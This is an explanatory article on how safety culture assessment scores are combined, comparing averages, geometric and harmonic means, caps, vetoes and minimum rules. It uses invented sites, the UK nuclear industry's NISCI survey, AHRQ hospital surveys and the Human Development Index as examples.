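# Compensatory and non-compensatory aggregation in safety culture assessment

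## What safety culture assessments measure and how results are combined

A safety culture assessment is meant to measure how much weight an organisation gives to safety when safety competes with output, cost and schedule. Operators of nuclear plants, airlines, railways, oil platforms and hospitals commission such assessments, and some regulators carry out their own. The assessors usually score several components separately, such as leadership, the reporting of problems and the readiness of staff to question a decision. An aggregation rule is the procedure for turning those scores into a conclusion, such as that a site is sound, has got worse or may not restart. The choice of rule determines whether good scores on some components can make up for a bad score on another.

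### Culture and climate

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in a 1986 report on that year's Chernobyl disaster. The term spread quickly, but the group had left its meaning open and had given no guidance on how to assess it. The group's *Safety Culture* (IAEA, 1991) addressed both. It defines safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in an organisation and its people, that ensure safety issues at nuclear plants get, as "an overriding priority", the "attention warranted by their significance".

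Outside the nuclear setting, safety culture means the shared values, assumptions and practices that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety. Ellis, Falkland and colleagues (2023), in *Issues and complexities in safety culture assessment in healthcare*, cite a count of more than 51 definitions.

Values and assumptions are hard to observe, though how hard is disputed, so the 1991 report relies on the visible traces they leave. The organisational psychologist Edgar Schein divided culture into three layers: artefacts that anyone can see, values that people profess, and underlying assumptions so familiar that nobody states them. Guldenmund (2010), in *Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture*, concludes from this model that if the assumptions are hidden even from the people who share them, there is no use in asking those people about them directly.

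Most assessments nevertheless ask people directly, so researchers use a separate term, safety climate, for what employees say at one point in time about how safety is treated. According to Glendon and Stanton's *Perspectives on safety culture*, a researcher whose only instrument is a questionnaire scale is measuring climate. Many authors use the two terms interchangeably, so a published "safety culture score" is often a climate score. The US National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) repeats an earlier Academies judgement that survey metrics are "the least important aspect of culture assessment and change". On that view, the main benefit of a survey is the conversation it starts.

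### Dimensions and evidence

A dimension is one component of safety culture that assessors score separately. There is no agreed list of dimensions. The IAEA's 2020 formulation has ten traits, including leader responsibility, work planning, continuous learning, raising concerns and questioning attitude. Ellis and colleagues report that healthcare surveys have one to twelve dimensions and 10 to 74 questions. In a tally they reproduce, 77% of existing healthcare assessments cover leadership, 49% cover reporting and freedom from blame, and under 16% cover staff wellbeing. Roughly half of these assessments therefore have no such heading under which to record a failure of reporting. Assessors choose the dimensions before applying an aggregation rule, so the rule cannot account for anything they left out.

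Questionnaires are the most convenient source of evidence because they reach a whole workforce anonymously. *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (IAEA, 2016) warns that their numbers can look more precise than they are, and that a response rate below 70% weakens them further. Surveys often fall below that rate. When the US Federal Aviation Administration surveyed its own aviation safety office in 2023, 37% of the staff replied. Interviews reveal the reasoning behind answers, but interviewees are not anonymous and may think the interviewer represents management. Observation captures what people do rather than what they say they do, but people behave differently when someone is watching.

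Inspection findings and plant records don't depend on opinion in the same way. The 1991 report recommends looking at the number and severity of significant events, the backlog of work orders and the time safety systems spend out of service. *Examples of Safety Culture Practices* (IAEA, 1998) collects cases of good and poor practice from regulatory inspections, company audits and plant assessments. The 2016 guide adds document reviews and focus groups, and treats using several methods as essential.

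### From single answers to a decision

Safety culture results are combined in several steps between an employee's survey response and a regulator's letter. Good results can offset bad ones at each step.

1. **Answers to items.** Analysts either give each answer a number and average the numbers, or they count the share of favourable answers. In an average, one 5 and one 1 come to the same as two 3s. The method matters more than one might expect. Ellis and colleagues describe a French university hospital where a change from the share of favourable answers to averaged sums raised the worst department's teamwork score by more than 10%.
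2. **Items to dimensions.** Suppose the reporting dimension has two items. Employees give 5 to "I know how to file a report" and 1 to "nobody gets into trouble for filing one". The dimension comes out at 3, which sounds middling, though no report is likely to arrive. Few items may stand behind such a score: in the 2023 aviation survey each respondent answered just two questions per trait.
3. **Respondents to groups.** A contented day shift can offset a frightened night shift. Glendon and Stanton object that adding up scores across departments presumes a single culture and leaves subcultures out of the picture. The IAEA guide compares a department out of line with the rest to a slipped disc, which can constrain the whole system.
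4. **Dimensions to a total.** Here strong leadership can offset weak reporting. Most arguments about aggregation concern this link. The alternative is to keep the profile, meaning the full set of dimension scores side by side without a total.
5. **Total to decision.** A manager or regulator compares the total with a threshold, or weighs it against other evidence. A plant with excellent engineering may get the benefit of the doubt on a poor culture result.

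In its guide, the IAEA holds that self-assessments are not quantitative in a way that would support a performance index. It tells assessors not to turn interview findings into numbers, but to compare the conclusions they have drawn from each method. Even without arithmetic, someone still has to decide whether a reassuring questionnaire outweighs an alarming set of interviews. That person is applying an aggregation rule, which is harder to check if it isn't written down.

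### What a rule may offset

Under a compensatory rule, a gain on one dimension can fully offset a loss on another. The ordinary average is the standard example. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) examines thirteen ways of combining indicators of national wellbeing and notes that, under an average, a country with uneven results can score as well as a balanced one. When the dimensions are weighted, the weights determine how large a gain on one is needed to offset a loss on another, as *Ratings and rankings* (2011) explains. If leadership has twice the weight of reporting, one extra point on leadership offsets two lost points on reporting.

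Letting high scores offset low ones is often harmless. OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) uses an index of technological achievement as an example. Finland ranked first with 74 out of 100, despite scoring only 19 on patents, because its universities, telephones and electricity supply all scored 100. Few readers would call that result absurd, since a country can license other people's inventions.

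A partly compensatory rule allows offsetting but makes it more expensive as the weak dimension gets weaker. The geometric mean works like this, because it multiplies the scores before taking a root. Take two dimensions that both stand at 3, and let one of them fall:

| Weak dimension falls to | Other dimension must reach, ordinary average | Other dimension must reach, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
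| 2 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 9 |

Under the geometric mean, offsetting the second loss would require a score of 9, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 5. The OECD handbook notes that the geometric mean also affects incentives, since an organisation gains most by improving its lowest score.

Under a non-compensatory rule, gains on other dimensions cannot offset a failing one. The simplest such rule takes the minimum of all the scores, while others use minimum requirements or vetoes. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), a paper on testing artificial intelligence, borrows the distinction between compensatory and non-compensatory rules from decision theory and relates it to the idea of a limiting factor, where the weakest component can bound what the whole system does. The OECD handbook rules out both the ordinary average and the geometric mean for anyone who thinks a loss on one dimension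 cannot be compensated.

Offsetting, in which good results cancel bad ones, is easy to confuse with accumulation, in which several minor failings add up to a more serious result. For example, an inspector who finds an expired training certificate, a missing signature and a late maintenance record may well record one serious finding, because together they suggest that nobody is checking. A rule can allow either offsetting or accumulation without the other. A regulator might count three minor findings as one major finding and still refuse to subtract anything for good practice elsewhere. Taking the minimum score prevents offsetting but also ignores accumulation, so a site with 2.0 on all six dimensions gets the same result as a site with one 2.0 and five 5.0s.

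### Two sites with the same average

Two invented sites make the problem concrete. Assessors have scored both from 1 to 5 on six dimensions.

| Dimension | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Work planning | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Communication | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Learning | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Questioning attitude | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Reporting | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| **Average** | **4.0** | **4.0** |

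A regulator has a reasonable case for treating the sites alike. Site B scores higher than site A on five of the six dimensions, and its one weakness has been identified and can be worked on. If the dimensions are separate goods, like patents and telephones, the average is a fair summary.

The case against letting high scores offset a low one is that reporting may not be separate from the other dimensions. The National Academies describe a widely used model, by the psychologist James Reason, in which reporting, just treatment, flexibility and learning are interrelated parts of an informed organisation. Site B's managers would struggle to learn from mistakes that their staff don't report. Employees who are afraid to report a fault may also be afraid to be frank with an interviewer, so the 1.5 for reporting may be a reason to doubt some of the 4.5s. A regulator who accepts these arguments will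 not treat site B as a slightly better version of site A with one flaw. However, how far strong dimensions make up for a weak one is an empirical question, and the two sites' scores are not enough to determine the answer.

Site A may also have a weakness that its scores don't show. Suppose that a fifth of its employees, all in maintenance, rate reporting at 1.0, while everyone else rates it at 4.75. The site's reporting score is then 0.8 × 4.75 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 4.0, as in the table. Site A would pass even the strictest rule for combining dimensions, because the high ratings had already offset the low ones when the analysts merged the departments.

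The suitable aggregation rule also depends on how the regulator will use the result. Ellis and colleagues list four main reasons for assessing safety culture in healthcare: to diagnose weaknesses, to track change, to compare organisations and to satisfy a regulatory requirement. In the last case, the regulator may be deciding whether to license a site.

A total is close to useless for diagnosis, because whoever has to repair site B needs to know about its score of 1.5, which appears in the profile but not in the average. A single number is more useful for comparison, since a league table has to be ordered, but the order depends partly on the aggregation rule. Sites A and B tie on an average, but A ranks higher under any rule that penalises imbalance. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues found in their worked example that the choice of method changed country rankings significantly.

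An average can hide changes over time, even when the same instrument and aggregation rule are used at each assessment. If the two columns were one site assessed two years apart, five dimensions would each have risen by half a point and reporting would have fallen by two and a half, but the average would not have changed. Glendon and Stanton report a milder, real case from an industrial organisation that used a 58-item questionnaire in 1994 and again in 1997. Scores improved significantly on seven factors, including work pressure, yet work pressure was still a problem for staff. A total score would have shown the improvement but not the remaining problem.

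Averages are least suited to licensing, which requires a yes-or-no decision. If a plant cannot run safely unless its staff report faults, then reporting is a critical dimension, meaning that failure on it is unacceptable even if the other five scores are all 4.5. That argues for a non-compensatory rule. But such a rule lets a single score stop a plant, and single scores are often unreliable. If site B's 1.5 came from two questions that a third of the workforce answered, it would be a much stronger reason to send in interviewers than to withdraw a licence.

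## From questionnaire answers to an average score

Calculating one average score from completed questionnaires is easy, but every step involves choosing how much a bad answer should count.

### Scoring the answers

The most widely used safety culture questionnaire in healthcare comes from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). AHRQ's *Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture, Version 2.0 User's Guide* (2019) explains the calculation with worked examples. Hospital staff answer most items on a scale from "strongly disagree" (1) to "strongly agree" (5). Some items describe a fault, such as disrespectful behaviour in the unit, so agreement indicates a weaker safety culture. The analyst reverses these answers by subtracting them from 6, which turns a 5 into a 1. The analyst also has to remove "Does not apply or don't know" answers, which are coded 9 and would otherwise count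 as scores above the maximum of 5. For its national database, AHRQ (2026) tells hospitals to submit negatively worded items unreversed, which avoids the risk of reversing them twice.

The next step is to summarise each item. In one of the guide's examples, 100 people give a usable answer to a question about teamwork: 10 strongly disagree, 20 disagree, 10 are neutral, 40 agree and 20 strongly agree. The mean is 3.4. AHRQ instead uses the share of favourable answers, which is 60%. The same change in answers can affect these two measures differently. If the 20 people who disagree became neutral, the mean would rise to 3.6 but the favourable share would stay at 60%. If the 10 neutral people agreed instead, the mean would rise to 3.5 and the favourable share to 70%.

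Neither figure shows how divided a unit is. If a second unit had 60 people who strongly agree and 40 who strongly disagree, its mean would also be 3.4 and its favourable share 60%, even though four times as many people chose the worst answer than in the first unit.

A dimension score is then the plain mean of its item scores. In the guide's example, three teamwork items at 71%, 64% and 75% give 70%. According to AHRQ's *Notes* on the older survey, AHRQ's earlier guide, from 2004, instead pooled the answers and took one overall percentage. Pooling the teamwork example gives 533 favourable answers out of 760, which is also 70%. The results can differ more when many people skip an awkward question, because pooling gives that question less weight, while a mean of item scores keeps it at full weight.

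AHRQ's instructions stop at the ten dimension scores. Anyone who wants a total has to take the last step themselves.

### The price of a lost point

The total is a weighted average:

T = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each x is a dimension score, each w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. If dimension j loses d points, a gain of d × wⱼ/wₖ points in dimension k restores the total. The gain needed doesn't depend on the starting scores, so a fall from 2.5 to 1.5 requires the same gain as a fall from 5.0 to 4.0.

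How much a low score on one dimension reduces the overall score also depends on the number of dimensions. With equal weights, losing one point on a dimension lowers the average by 0.17 when there are six dimensions and by 0.10 when there are ten. Adding dimensions to make a questionnaire more thorough therefore reduces the effect of each failure on the average.

### The British nuclear inventory

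Shaw (2023), an inspector at Great Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), explains in *Development of a safety culture model and measure* that ONR commissioned a questionnaire for the whole nuclear industry in 2022 because it saw weaknesses in the existing ones. Siegl, Clarke and colleagues describe in *Development of a Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory (NISCI)* how a University of Manchester team built it. The team started with 90 items and dropped 22 based on a first survey of 952 people at eight of the country's 17 licensed nuclear organisations. It dropped eight more based on a second survey, in April 2023, of 3,480 people at 15 organisations. The final 60 items cover 15 sub-dimensions, with four items each, grouped into six dimensions.

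The 2023 industry means were as follows, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Dimension | Sub-dimensions | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Senior leadership | Communication 3.80, consistency 3.59, openness 3.91 | 3.77 |
| Line management | Communication 4.01, consistency 4.28, openness 4.07 | 4.12 |
| Immersion (feeling valued and engaged) | Feeling valued 3.54, disengaged 1.96 | 3.79 |
| Accountability | Presence of accountability 3.40, blame versus just culture 3.47 | 3.44 |
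| Challenge | Questioning attitude 4.33, sensitivity to weak signals 4.46 | 4.40 |
| Reporting | Feeling safe 3.81, confidence 3.44, informed compliance 4.17 | 3.80 |
| **Overall** | | **3.89** |

"Disengaged" is a reversed sub-dimension, so its score of 1.96 enters the calculation as 4.04. The plain average of the six dimensions is 3.89, the overall score that Siegl and colleagues published. Averaging the 15 sub-dimensions directly also gives 3.89, so the published score fits either method, but the two methods weight the dimensions differently. If all dimensions have equal weight, a one-point gain in accountability offsets a one-point loss in reporting. If all sub-dimensions have equal weight, it takes a gain of 1.5 points, because reporting has three sub-dimensions and accountability has two.

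Suppose reporting fell from 3.80 to 2.00 and nothing else changed. On this scale, 2 is the score of someone who disagrees that reporting is safe or worthwhile. With six equally weighted dimensions, the average score would fall by 1.80 ÷ 6 = 0.30, to 3.59. An extra 0.36 on each of the other five dimensions would bring it back to 3.89. The scale allows this, since challenge, the highest-scoring dimension, would only need to reach 4.76.

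A collapse of that size is extreme, but more ordinary declines also barely change the total. ONR's *A Practical Guide for Enhancing Safety Culture* (2025) gives each sub-dimension a "score to investigate", set one standard deviation below the mean of the 15 organisations. An organisation at or below this score should treat that sub-dimension as a high priority. An organisation that is exactly at this score on all three parts of reporting, and average on everything else, has three high-priority problems but a total only 0.04 below the average.

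These investigation scores are relative to the rest of the industry, so they can also miss a weakness that the whole industry shares. The investigation score is 4.43 for sensitivity to weak signals but only 3.32 for presence of accountability, so a 4.40 on the first calls for investigation while a 3.40 on the second does not. Conversely, ONR warns that a low rank in a good industry need not mean poor performance.

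Scores also offset each other within dimensions. The reporting dimension includes informed compliance, which covers understanding and following rules. Informed compliance scored 4.17, well above the 3.44 for confidence that anyone will act on a report. Without it, reporting would have scored about 3.63 instead of 3.80. Compliance began as a separate dimension, but the researchers merged it with reporting when their statistical analysis showed that the two overlapped. The merger may well be statistically sound, but it allows high scores for following procedures to offset low scores for confidence that reporting does any good.

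The researchers made the opposite choice on leadership, separating senior leaders from line managers because people in early trials said their answers depended on which leaders the question meant. Senior leaders scored 3.59 for consistency, meaning whether leaders do what they say, and line managers scored 4.28. A single leadership dimension would have averaged these to 3.94, and the profile would not have shown that workers trusted their line managers more than senior leaders.

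### What the inspectors' ratings add

Siegl and colleagues checked the inventory against the judgement of 67 ONR inspectors, who gave 186 ratings of the 15 organisations. Each rating covered 11 points, including learning from events, maintenance of equipment, openness with the regulator and accident record. When the researchers split the organisations into high and low performers, the high performers had significantly better totals and better scores on all six dimensions.

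In a three-way split, the high and medium performers both scored higher than the low performers on the total and on every dimension. But only senior leadership, accountability and reporting separated the high performers from the medium ones, who scored about the same as them on line management, immersion and challenge. If that pattern is real, an equally weighted total gives half its weight to dimensions that do not help distinguish a good organisation from a very good one. Challenge may not separate the two groups because everyone scores so high on it that there is little room for a difference.

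This is decent evidence that the total tracks something inspectors care about, but much weaker evidence that it is safe to use for an organisation with one failing dimension. The researchers sorted organisations by their mean rating, so they were comparing one average with another, and a plant with excellent maintenance but a very poor attitude to the regulator could land in the middle group. They also had to leave out accident and incident data, because accidents and incidents are rare in nuclear power and the organisations had no common way of recording them.

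Employees' own ratings support the same conclusion but have a similar limitation. The six dimensions together explained 48% of the variation in how people rated their organisation's safety performance and 17% of the variation in how they rated their own. But the same people answered both sets of questions, and someone who is happy at work will probably give favourable answers to both.

ONR reports in *Improving nuclear safety culture with the Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory* (2026) that over half of licensed sites have adopted the inventory since its launch in June 2025. It stresses that the inventory sets no targets and is not a regulatory judgement, so no licence depends on whether an organisation scores 3.89 or 3.59. According to ONR's *Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory (NISCI)* page, the software reports results for each of the six dimensions, and ONR's policy is to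 withhold attributable results from its own inspectors.

### Who disappears in the average

The published score of 3.89 gives every respondent equal weight. ONR's guide uses the same 2023 survey but gives every organisation equal weight, so that large organisations don't dominate. On that basis, the overall score is about 4.04. Since the answers are the same, organisations with more respondents must have tended to score lower. The change in weighting moves the industry's score by 0.15, half as much as a fall in the reporting score from 3.80 to 2.00 would.

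A failing department lowers an organisation's total score by its share of the respondents, times its gap from everyone else, times the weight of the dimension. For the unhappy maintenance staff at the invented site A, that is 0.2 × 3.75 ÷ 6, or 0.125 of a point. The calculation does not depend on what the department does, so canteen staff with the same share and gap would lower the total by the same amount.

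ONR's guide acknowledges that averages can mask weak areas, and the inventory's software can filter results by site, department or work area. But the guide tells organisations not to judge single teams against the industry benchmarks, because one unhappy employee can drag down a small team's average. Averages for smaller groups mask less, but it is harder to tell whether a low one reflects a poor culture or a temporary problem.

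A survey of five public hospitals in Eswatini shows how an average can hide large differences between hospitals. In *Assessment of patient safety culture among healthcare employees*, Ndlela, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an older version of the AHRQ questionnaire with 12 dimensions. Across all five hospitals, 43% of answers about how often staff report events were favourable, ranging from 28% at Mbabane, the country's main referral hospital, to 66% at Piggs Peak. Yet both of these hospitals average 51% over the 12 dimensions, because Piggs Peak scored lower on others, such as staffing (18% against Mbabane's 30%). These figures are rough, since only 278 people took part, under a fifth of the workforce.

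### A better average with worse reporting

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Patient safety culture in private hospitals in China*, provide a clearer case, with a much higher response rate. They gave a Mandarin translation of the current AHRQ survey to staff at nine hospitals and 11 clinics in one private network, and analysed 3,062 responses, from 79% of the people they approached. They then set the results beside those of the 2021 US database. Some of the ten dimensions were:

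| Dimension | Chinese network, % favourable | US database, % favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational learning | 89 | 72 |
| Teamwork | 88 | 82 |
| Handoffs and information exchange | 83 | 64 |
| Hospital management support | 82 | 67 |
| Staffing and work pace | 55 | 58 |
| Reporting patient safety events | 51 | 74 |
| **Average of all ten dimensions** | **76** | **71** |

(The published table has two rows labelled "Communication about error". One of them must be "Response to error", which the survey also measures. The slip does not affect the row for event reporting or the averages.)

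The Chinese network's higher average reflects higher scores on eight of the ten dimensions. But it scored 23 points lower on event reporting, which the average barely shows. Even if nobody in the Chinese network had answered favourably about event reporting, its average would have been 71%, equal to that of the United States.

Liu and colleagues also sorted the dimensions into bands. A dimension above 75% counts as a strength, and one below 50% needs improvement. Seven of the Chinese dimensions were strengths and none needed improvement, because event reporting, at 51%, was just above the lower threshold. The US score for event reporting was 74%, just below the upper threshold, so both scores fell in the middle band. Round-number thresholds can therefore hide large differences even when the dimensions aren't added up. Liu and colleagues did identify event reporting as an area with potential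 for improvement.

It is less certain that staff in the Chinese network really report fewer events. In the survey, 44% said they had reported at least one event in the past year, against 46% in the US data. The gap in the dimension score may partly reflect how people in the two countries understood the questions. Asked to grade patient safety in their unit, 65% of staff in the Chinese network chose "excellent" or "very good", against 69% in the United States. The Chinese network is slightly behind on this overall grade, even though its average across the dimensions is higher.

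### Weights from experts

If some dimensions matter more than others, an index can give them more weight. In *Development of a New Index to Assessing the Safety Culture*, Eskandari, Haghparast Ghomesheh and colleagues (2025) do this with ten indicators drawn from Schein's three layers of culture. Because they think questionnaires pick up employees' mood, they have auditors score each indicator from 1 to 5 using documents and other evidence.

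To find the weights, 16 academics, safety managers and industry professionals compared the indicators in pairs. The analytic hierarchy process turns such comparisons into weights that add up to 1. High priority of safety had the highest weight at 0.157, followed by employee involvement at 0.127. Quality of documentation had the lowest at 0.026.

These weights prevent some offsetting. The largest weight is about six times the smallest, and a score on a scale from 1 to 5 can rise by at most four points, so no improvement in documentation can make up for a full point lost on the priority of safety. Indicators with larger weights can still easily offset one another. For example, a gain of 0.81 points on the priority of safety makes up for a one-point loss on employee involvement.

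The researchers tried the index on a detergent manufacturer in Tehran, which scored 3.62. With equal weights it would have scored 3.72, so the experts' weights lowered the score by 0.10. The company scored 2.33 for employee involvement and 2.66 for managers' knowledge, both below the minimum of 3 that the index sets for every indicator. Its total also fell short of the target range of 4 to 5, which the researchers attributed to these two indicators. They explain only part of the shortfall, because raising both to 3 would bring the total to just 3.74. The company could reach 4.08 without improving either one if it got full marks for the priority of safety, the view of safety and the management of professional competence, and then only the separate minimum would reveal the two weaknesses.

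The experts said which indicator was more important, but the formula uses their answers to set how much of one indicator makes up for a shortfall in another. Someone can sensibly believe that the priority of safety matters a bit more than employee involvement without agreeing that 0.81 of a point on the first makes up for a whole point on the second. The experts' comparisons were highly consistent, but this only means that they didn't contradict themselves. A trial at one company cannot settle whether the weights have anything to do with accidents.

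### The case for averaging

Averaging can still be reasonable. If the dimensions tend to rise and fall together, few organisations will have five excellent scores and one terrible one, and the average will usually lose little information. In the first NISCI survey, correlations between sub-dimensions of different dimensions ranged from 0.33 to 0.85, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one.

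An average is also less noisy than the individual dimension scores, so one unlucky score is less likely to cause a false alarm. If the scores have independent random errors of the same typical size, the error in the average of six is smaller by a factor of √6, or about 2.4. Averaging also saves effort by allowing a shorter questionnaire. Siegl and colleagues found that a 15-item version of their inventory measured safety culture as validly as the 60-item version, though they still prefer the full version for decisions because it gives more detail.

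Finally, a single score makes comparison easier. With 15 separate scores, a manager who wants to look good can pick one that went up, which a fixed formula at least prevents.

How much these arguments are worth depends on what the dimensions are.

### One trait or separate ingredients

Three thermometers in the same bath all measure the temperature of the water. If two of them read 38 degrees and one reads 20, the third is probably faulty, because the other two agree. Averaging makes sense because the readings differ only through measurement error. Removing one thermometer makes the average somewhat less precise, but it still estimates the water's temperature.

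A car's brakes, steering and tyres together make it roadworthy, but none of them is a measure of the others. If the steering and tyres are perfect and the brakes score 1, nobody concludes that the brake test must have been wrong. Leaving the brakes out would also change what the total measures.

On the trait view, each dimension score is xᵢ = T + eᵢ, where T is the organisation's underlying safety culture and eᵢ is an error. A simple sum then estimates T, because the errors tend to cancel. (Dimensions that reflect the trait more faithfully should have more weight, but the principle is the same.) On the ingredients view, there is no T behind the scores, and the total exists only once somebody has chosen the weights. Using a simple sum then means treating a point of leadership as worth a point of reporting at every level of both. Good measurement cannot establish that equivalence, because it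 depends on a judgement about what the organisation can do without.

Safety culture probably has some of each:

xᵢ = T + sᵢ + eᵢ

The extra term sᵢ is a real effect specific to that dimension. For example, a plant's managers may be sincere and capable, but a botched disciplinary case has scared everyone out of filing reports. Averaging six dimensions divides both sᵢ and the error by six. It can't reduce one without the other, because both appear only as a score that is out of line with the rest.

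The evidence from the British inventory is mixed. Two sub-dimensions with a correlation of 0.85 share about 72% of their variation, which favours a common trait. At a correlation of 0.33 they share only 11%, so they could easily be separate ingredients of safety culture. The statistical tests also supported six distinguishable dimensions. ONR assumes that reporting can change without the other dimensions when it lets an organisation re-survey reporting alone to see whether a campaign has worked.

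Even high correlations would not settle the question. The 952 people behind these figures were individual employees, and a contented employee is likely to answer favourably throughout. That produces correlations between dimensions whether or not organisations that are good at one tend to be good at another. The dimensions may also influence each other without sharing a single cause. In Siegl and colleagues' original model, each element lays the foundation for the next, and ONR's guide describes how a habit of blaming people makes them afraid to challenge and to report. Such a chain of causes also produces strong correlations, but when one element fails, strength in the earlier ones does not help much.

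Reliability statistics are also a poor guide. The usual one, Cronbach's alpha, has a maximum of 1 and rises with both the average correlation between the parts and the number of parts. Six equally variable dimensions that correlate at 0.33 would have an alpha of about 0.75, above the 0.7 that researchers commonly accept. Liu and colleagues report an alpha of 0.91 for their whole questionnaire, even though the same data fitted a model with ten separate dimensions. A high alpha shows that a total is repeatable, but not that it measures one thing.

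Measuring a dimension again, with more questions and preferably with interviews, can show whether a single low score is a real failing or an error, since an error will tend to disappear. This also weakens the argument for averaging across dimensions to reduce noise. Twelve questions about reporting, as in the full NISCI, give a steadier reporting score than the three in the shortest version, without mixing in opinions of the senior leadership.

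## Rules that limit or forbid offsetting

Suppose more questions and interviews confirm site B's score of 1.5 for reporting. The regulator must then decide how far five scores of 4.5 should make up for a real failing. The table applies the ordinary average and seven rules that limit or forbid offsetting to the two invented sites, with the rules ordered roughly from the most lenient to the strictest. In the formulas, m is the mean of the scores and s is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread around the mean.

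| Rule | Formula | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (ordinary average) | (x₁ + … + xₙ) ÷ n | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Geometric mean | (x₁ × … × xₙ)^(1/n) | 4.00 | 3.75 |
| Harmonic mean | n ÷ (1/x₁ + … + 1/xₙ) | 4.00 | 3.38 |
| Penalty for an uneven profile | m − s | 4.00 | 2.88 |
| Cap | The smaller of m and (lowest score + 1) | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Cut-off on every dimension | Pass if every score is at least 3 | Pass | Fail |
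| Veto on reporting | Pass if m is at least 3.5 and reporting is at least 3 | Pass | Fail |
| Minimum | Lowest score | 4.00 | 1.50 |

The margin of 1 in the cap and the pass marks of 3 and 3.5 are illustrative. Other values would change where those rules appear in the table.

### Means that give low scores more influence

Halving a score lowers the geometric mean by the same percentage whether the score falls from 5.0 to 2.5 or from 3.0 to 1.5. The harmonic mean averages the reciprocals of the scores and inverts the result. Because reciprocals grow quickly as scores approach zero, a low score has even more influence on the harmonic mean than on the geometric mean.

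The geometric and harmonic means both make a low score harder to offset. If site B's reporting score fell slightly further, an equal gain on one of the strong dimensions would make up for it under the ordinary average. Under the geometric mean, the gain would have to be three times as large, because the strong scores are three times the weak one. Under the harmonic mean, it would have to be nine times as large. If reporting stayed at 1.5, site B could still match site A's geometric mean of 4.00 by raising its other five scores to 4.87. To match site A's harmonic mean, it would need 6.0 on all five, which the scale doesn't allow.

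The geometric mean is more lenient than its reputation suggests. A site that scores 1.0, the worst possible score, on reporting and 5.0 on everything else has a geometric mean of 3.82 and a harmonic mean of 3.00. If the pass mark were 3.5, that site would pass under the geometric mean. The OECD handbook calls the geometric mean an "in-between solution". Its main practical merit may be the incentive it creates to improve low scores. Half a point more on reporting would add 0.18 to site B's geometric mean, while half a point more on any other single dimension would add only 0.07. Under an ordinary average, either improvement would add 0.08.

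The arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means and the minimum all belong to one family, the power mean:

Mₚ = [(x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) ÷ n]^(1/p)

The formula gives the ordinary average at p = 1 and the harmonic mean at p = −1. It is undefined at p = 0 but approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the minimum. Site B gets 2.14 at p = −5 and 1.79 at p = −10.

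A regulator can choose p by deciding how particular cases should score, since few people have an opinion on whether p should be −1 or −2 for safety culture. For example, if a site with 1.5 for reporting should never reach 3.5, even with full marks on the other five dimensions, p has to be about −1.2 or lower.

### Where the scale starts

A defect of the geometric and harmonic means is that how much a low score reduces them, relative to the ordinary average, depends on how the answers are numbered. If the analyst codes the answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, site B has five scores of 3.5 and one of 0.5, though no answer has changed. Its ordinary average falls by exactly 1, from 4.00 to 3.00. Its geometric mean falls from 3.75 to 2.53, which is 3.53 on the old scale, and its harmonic mean falls from 3.38 to 1.75, which is 2.75 on the old scale.

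The coding can also change which site scores higher. Suppose a site C scores 3.6 on every dimension when answers are coded from 1 to 5. Its geometric mean is then 3.60, below site B's 3.75. If the same answers are coded from 0 to 4, site C's geometric mean is 2.60, above site B's 2.53.

This happens because the geometric mean depends on the ratios between scores. Site B's strong scores are three times its weak one under the first coding and seven times under the second. Ratios are meaningful for quantities with a natural zero, such as a backlog of work orders, where 40 overdue jobs are twice as many as 20. Questionnaire scores have no natural zero, because the 1 for "strongly disagree" is only a label for the lowest answer and doesn't mean an absence of safety culture. A site that scores 4 for reporting therefore doesn't have twice as much of it as a site that scores 2.

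The OECD handbook summarises a result by Ebert and Welsch on which data suit which rule. An ordinary average needs the same unit on every dimension, but not a natural zero. The geometric mean suits positive quantities that have a natural zero, even when their units differ. By this standard, questionnaire scores fit the ordinary average better, though they may not fully meet its requirements, because the step from "disagree" to "neutral" may not be the same size as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". The minimum only requires that scores on different dimensions can be ranked against each other.

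An assessor who still wants a geometric mean should calculate it under both codings and see whether the conclusion changes.

### The Human Development Index

The best-known index to have changed its aggregation rule, the Human Development Index of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), ran into the same problem. It combines life expectancy, schooling and income. UNDP scores each on a scale from 0 at a fixed lower bound to 1 at a fixed upper bound. The index was the ordinary average of the three scores until 2010 and has been their geometric mean since then.

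The formula changed because an ordinary average treats the dimensions as perfect substitutes. Rodríguez, then head of research at the office that produces the index, defended the new formula in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. He argued that a country hit by an HIV epidemic should put more emphasis on health than it did before the crisis. Under the old formula, an improvement in health counted the same however bad health had become. UNDP's 2010 report added that the geometric mean captures how well rounded a country's performance is. The economist Meghnad Desai had objected to perfect substitution in 1991, and Herrero, Martínez and Villar (2010) had proposed the same replacement in *Improving the Measurement of Human Development*.

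The economist Martin Ravallion, the leading critic of the new rule, agreed in NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) that the old rule's perfect substitutability was dubious. But he thought the remedy brought new problems, including much lower scores for many countries in sub-Saharan Africa. Rodríguez replied that the region's average had fallen only from 64.1% of the world average to 62.3%.

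The 2010 report described the effect on country rankings as moderate, which is not very surprising because the three components tend to be correlated. *Review of HDI Critiques and Potential Improvements* (Kovacevic, 2010) lists their high correlation among the standing criticisms of the index. The choice of rule therefore matters mainly for the few countries with very uneven profiles.

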